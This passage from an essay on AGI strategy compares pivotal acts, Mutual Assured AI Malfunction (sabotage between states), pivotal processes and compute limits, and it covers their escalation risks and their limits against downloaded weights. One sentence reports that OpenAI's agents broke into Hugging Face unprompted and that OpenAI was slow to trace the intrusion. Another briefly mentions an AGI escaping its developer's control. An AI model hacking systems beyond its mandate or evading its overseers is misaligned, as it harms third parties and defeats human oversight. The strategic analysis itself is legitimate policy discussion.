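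Somebody would have to keep enforcing the halt for it to last. The single act would then become a permanent institution, with all the problems of a worldwide system for restricting compute but without a treaty to support it.

Even a perfectly enforced halt might not give the winners much time, because internal pressure could still force them to decide quickly which goals to give a much more powerful successor. They might choose badly if they had not studied the question beforehand.

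In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects progress to be slow enough that the first AGI couldn't make machines that melt GPUs. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them, then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. This might fail or lead to a nuclear war, and a company's leaders might not dare to try it. A government would be more likely to try, but the risk of nuclear war would also be greater.

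The hacking part of Herd's scenario is less speculative than it was when he wrote it in 2024, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The monitoring part still looks very difficult, since OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible.

Herd thinks that if nobody carries out a pivotal act, more and more people will get AGIs that can improve themselves, until one owner orders a surprise attack. He takes some comfort in the world having survived nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them. If, for example, each AGI owner had an independent 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack over ten years would be 26% with three owners, 60% with nine, and almost 100% with a hundred.

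One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone, so can the first responsible owner of an AGI, and a pivotal act is not so difficult after all. Herd accepted that an attack and a pivotal act depend on the same capabilities, but replied that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction. They might delay until acting would be even bloodier, and the worst owner might strike first. This reply is reasonable, but it makes people's willingness to act the main obstacle, and that could change quickly in a crisis. Herd later decided that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk. He hopes they will declare a global moratorium, share the benefits of their AGI widely and use as little force as possible. Byrnes also considered forcible prevention, but doubted that anyone would manage it.

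### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments already have spies, hackers and missiles, so they don't need an aligned AGI to stop a rival's project. Yudkowsky supported a version of this in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a non-member's data centre by airstrike (MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a version that can start without a treaty, which their *Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country with the only superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that neither would happen, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every great power expects this, none has much reason to race for superintelligence.

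The attacks would start small and become more severe if the rival refused to stop:

1. covert sabotage, such as secretly interfering with the training of a model
2. open cyberattacks on the project
3. physical attacks on data centres, for example with missiles
4. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next one. The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation. But under MAIM a country strikes before its rival succeeds, as it might against another country's nuclear weapons programme.

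Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries will behave roughly like this anyway, and want to make the result more stable. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney puts the chance that their prediction is right at about 25%. He multiplies three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. He based these estimates on his own judgement, and treats the three steps as largely independent.

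### Seeing what a rival is doing

A government can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that supporters of MAIM rely too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms and more efficient use of data also matter, and they are harder to see from outside. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 surprised them in January 2025. Progress might also come in sudden bursts or be spread across many laboratories. Spying on a rival's project could increase tensions too, because the information also helps a country build its own.

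If a government misses a real project, its rival might gain permanent dominance, and if it mistakes an ordinary cloud computing expansion for a race to superintelligence, it might start a war. Even a 5% chance of a serious false alarm each year adds up to about a 40% chance of at least one in ten years.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, which would leave time to respond. They add that a vague threat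 can still deter, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

MIRI objects that this line comes dangerously late and that AI takes over research gradually. Events at OpenAI in 2026 support this objection. The company's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February, but the public learned of it only when OpenAI published the figures in November. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, but it would have been hard to say on which day a rival should have acted.

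Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process, starting with ordinary espionage and moving towards inspections as governments see the danger of guessing. That seems possible, but the early period would be the most dangerous, because governments would have weak information and strong fears.

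### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

Sabotage might only slow a project down. A developer that discovers interference can go back to an earlier saved version of its model. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace.

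Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI is unusually vulnerable to sabotage at the moment. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, few companies have good security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A country that tried to protect all of this would have less money and time for research. A delay of several years could also be very valuable, even if the rival never gave up.

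Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a country loses its AI project whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked, so it has no reason to give in. They also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing for total dominance is the real coercion, and that a country that carries on must also pay for its defence and risk more severe attacks. Their second reply answers the first criticism only if the later attacks threaten something other than the project, and those attacks are also the most likely to cause a war.

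Suppose a rival's project would lead to domination with probability *q*, sabotage would prevent this with probability *s* and start a war with probability *w*, and domination and war would cost the saboteur *D* and *W*. Sabotage is then worthwhile roughly when

*qsD* > *wW*.

If *q* is 70%, *s* is 50% and war is twice as bad as domination, a government should attack only if it thinks the chance of war is below 17.5%. If better security reduces *s*, that threshold falls. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a particularly unstable case in which projects become so resistant to hacking and covert sabotage that only missiles can stop them.

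The chance of war may be hard to judge. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would kill them both, but either can provoke the other until one of them starts it by accident.

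Officials may already be thinking along these lines. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former American national security official Jacob Stokes has discussed options for a world in which China reaches AGI first, including cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous last resort, missiles and bombs. Iran has already hit Amazon data centres with missiles.

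Another drawback of MAIM is that it works best if AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage, and the same weaknesses would make it easier to steal a model's weights. Delaney suggests that a government in favour of MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. One defender of MAIM counts theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might reassure the rival government, but it would also give another actor the dangerous capability, perhaps without any control measures, and the thief could then lose the weights to someone else.

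Some researchers at RAND prefer measures that make a rival's lead less threatening. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) emphasises resilience, drawing on how countries stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country were confident that it could survive a rival's AGI, it would have less reason to attack. These measures would not protect anyone from an AGI that escaped its developer's control and could overcome those defences.

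### Who decides, and what happens to downloaded weights

The table compares the proposals with negotiated compute limits, which pursue the same goal by agreement.

| Proposal | Who decides for everyone else | Most serious likely error | Danger of escalation | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act by one project | A few people at a company | The AGI is misaligned | Very high, since governments might respond with force | None, unless it also destroys or monitors ordinary computers |
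| Pivotal process | Many institutions and countries | It is too slow, or wrongly shuts down harmless systems | Lower, but rises if it coerces countries that refuse | Could shut down copies it detects |
| Sabotage between states | Each great power's government | A false alarm, or a missed project | High, especially after the first physical attack | Almost none |
| Negotiated compute limits | Governments that sign | Secret training goes unnoticed | Lower, unless members attack outsiders | Limits how many copies people can run |

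A company has the weakest claim to stop all the others, since nobody elected it and the people affected would have no chance to object. A government at least answers to its own citizens, but not to the foreigners whose data centres it would attack. A process involving many countries has a better claim, but each country could delay it. People who expect a catastrophe within a year or two may find the delay unacceptable, while those who think there is more time have good reason to insist on broad consent.

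MAIM is meant for states with large, visible projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, because someone running a downloaded model at home has no data centre to lose and so can't be deterred by a threat to destroy one. Bombing the company that released the model wouldn't remove the downloaded copies. Delaney thinks a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set its AI development back by years, but by Vermeer's figures each explosion would strongly affect only a small area, which suggests that many computers elsewhere would survive.

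Even burning every GPU might miss some copies of an open-weight model, because people could keep the weights on ordinary disks and run them slowly on other processors. Eliminating every copy would require searching or monitoring nearly every computer in the world. Sabotage, treaties and pivotal acts would all do far more against a dangerous open-weight model before its release, when they could still stop its developer from finishing training.
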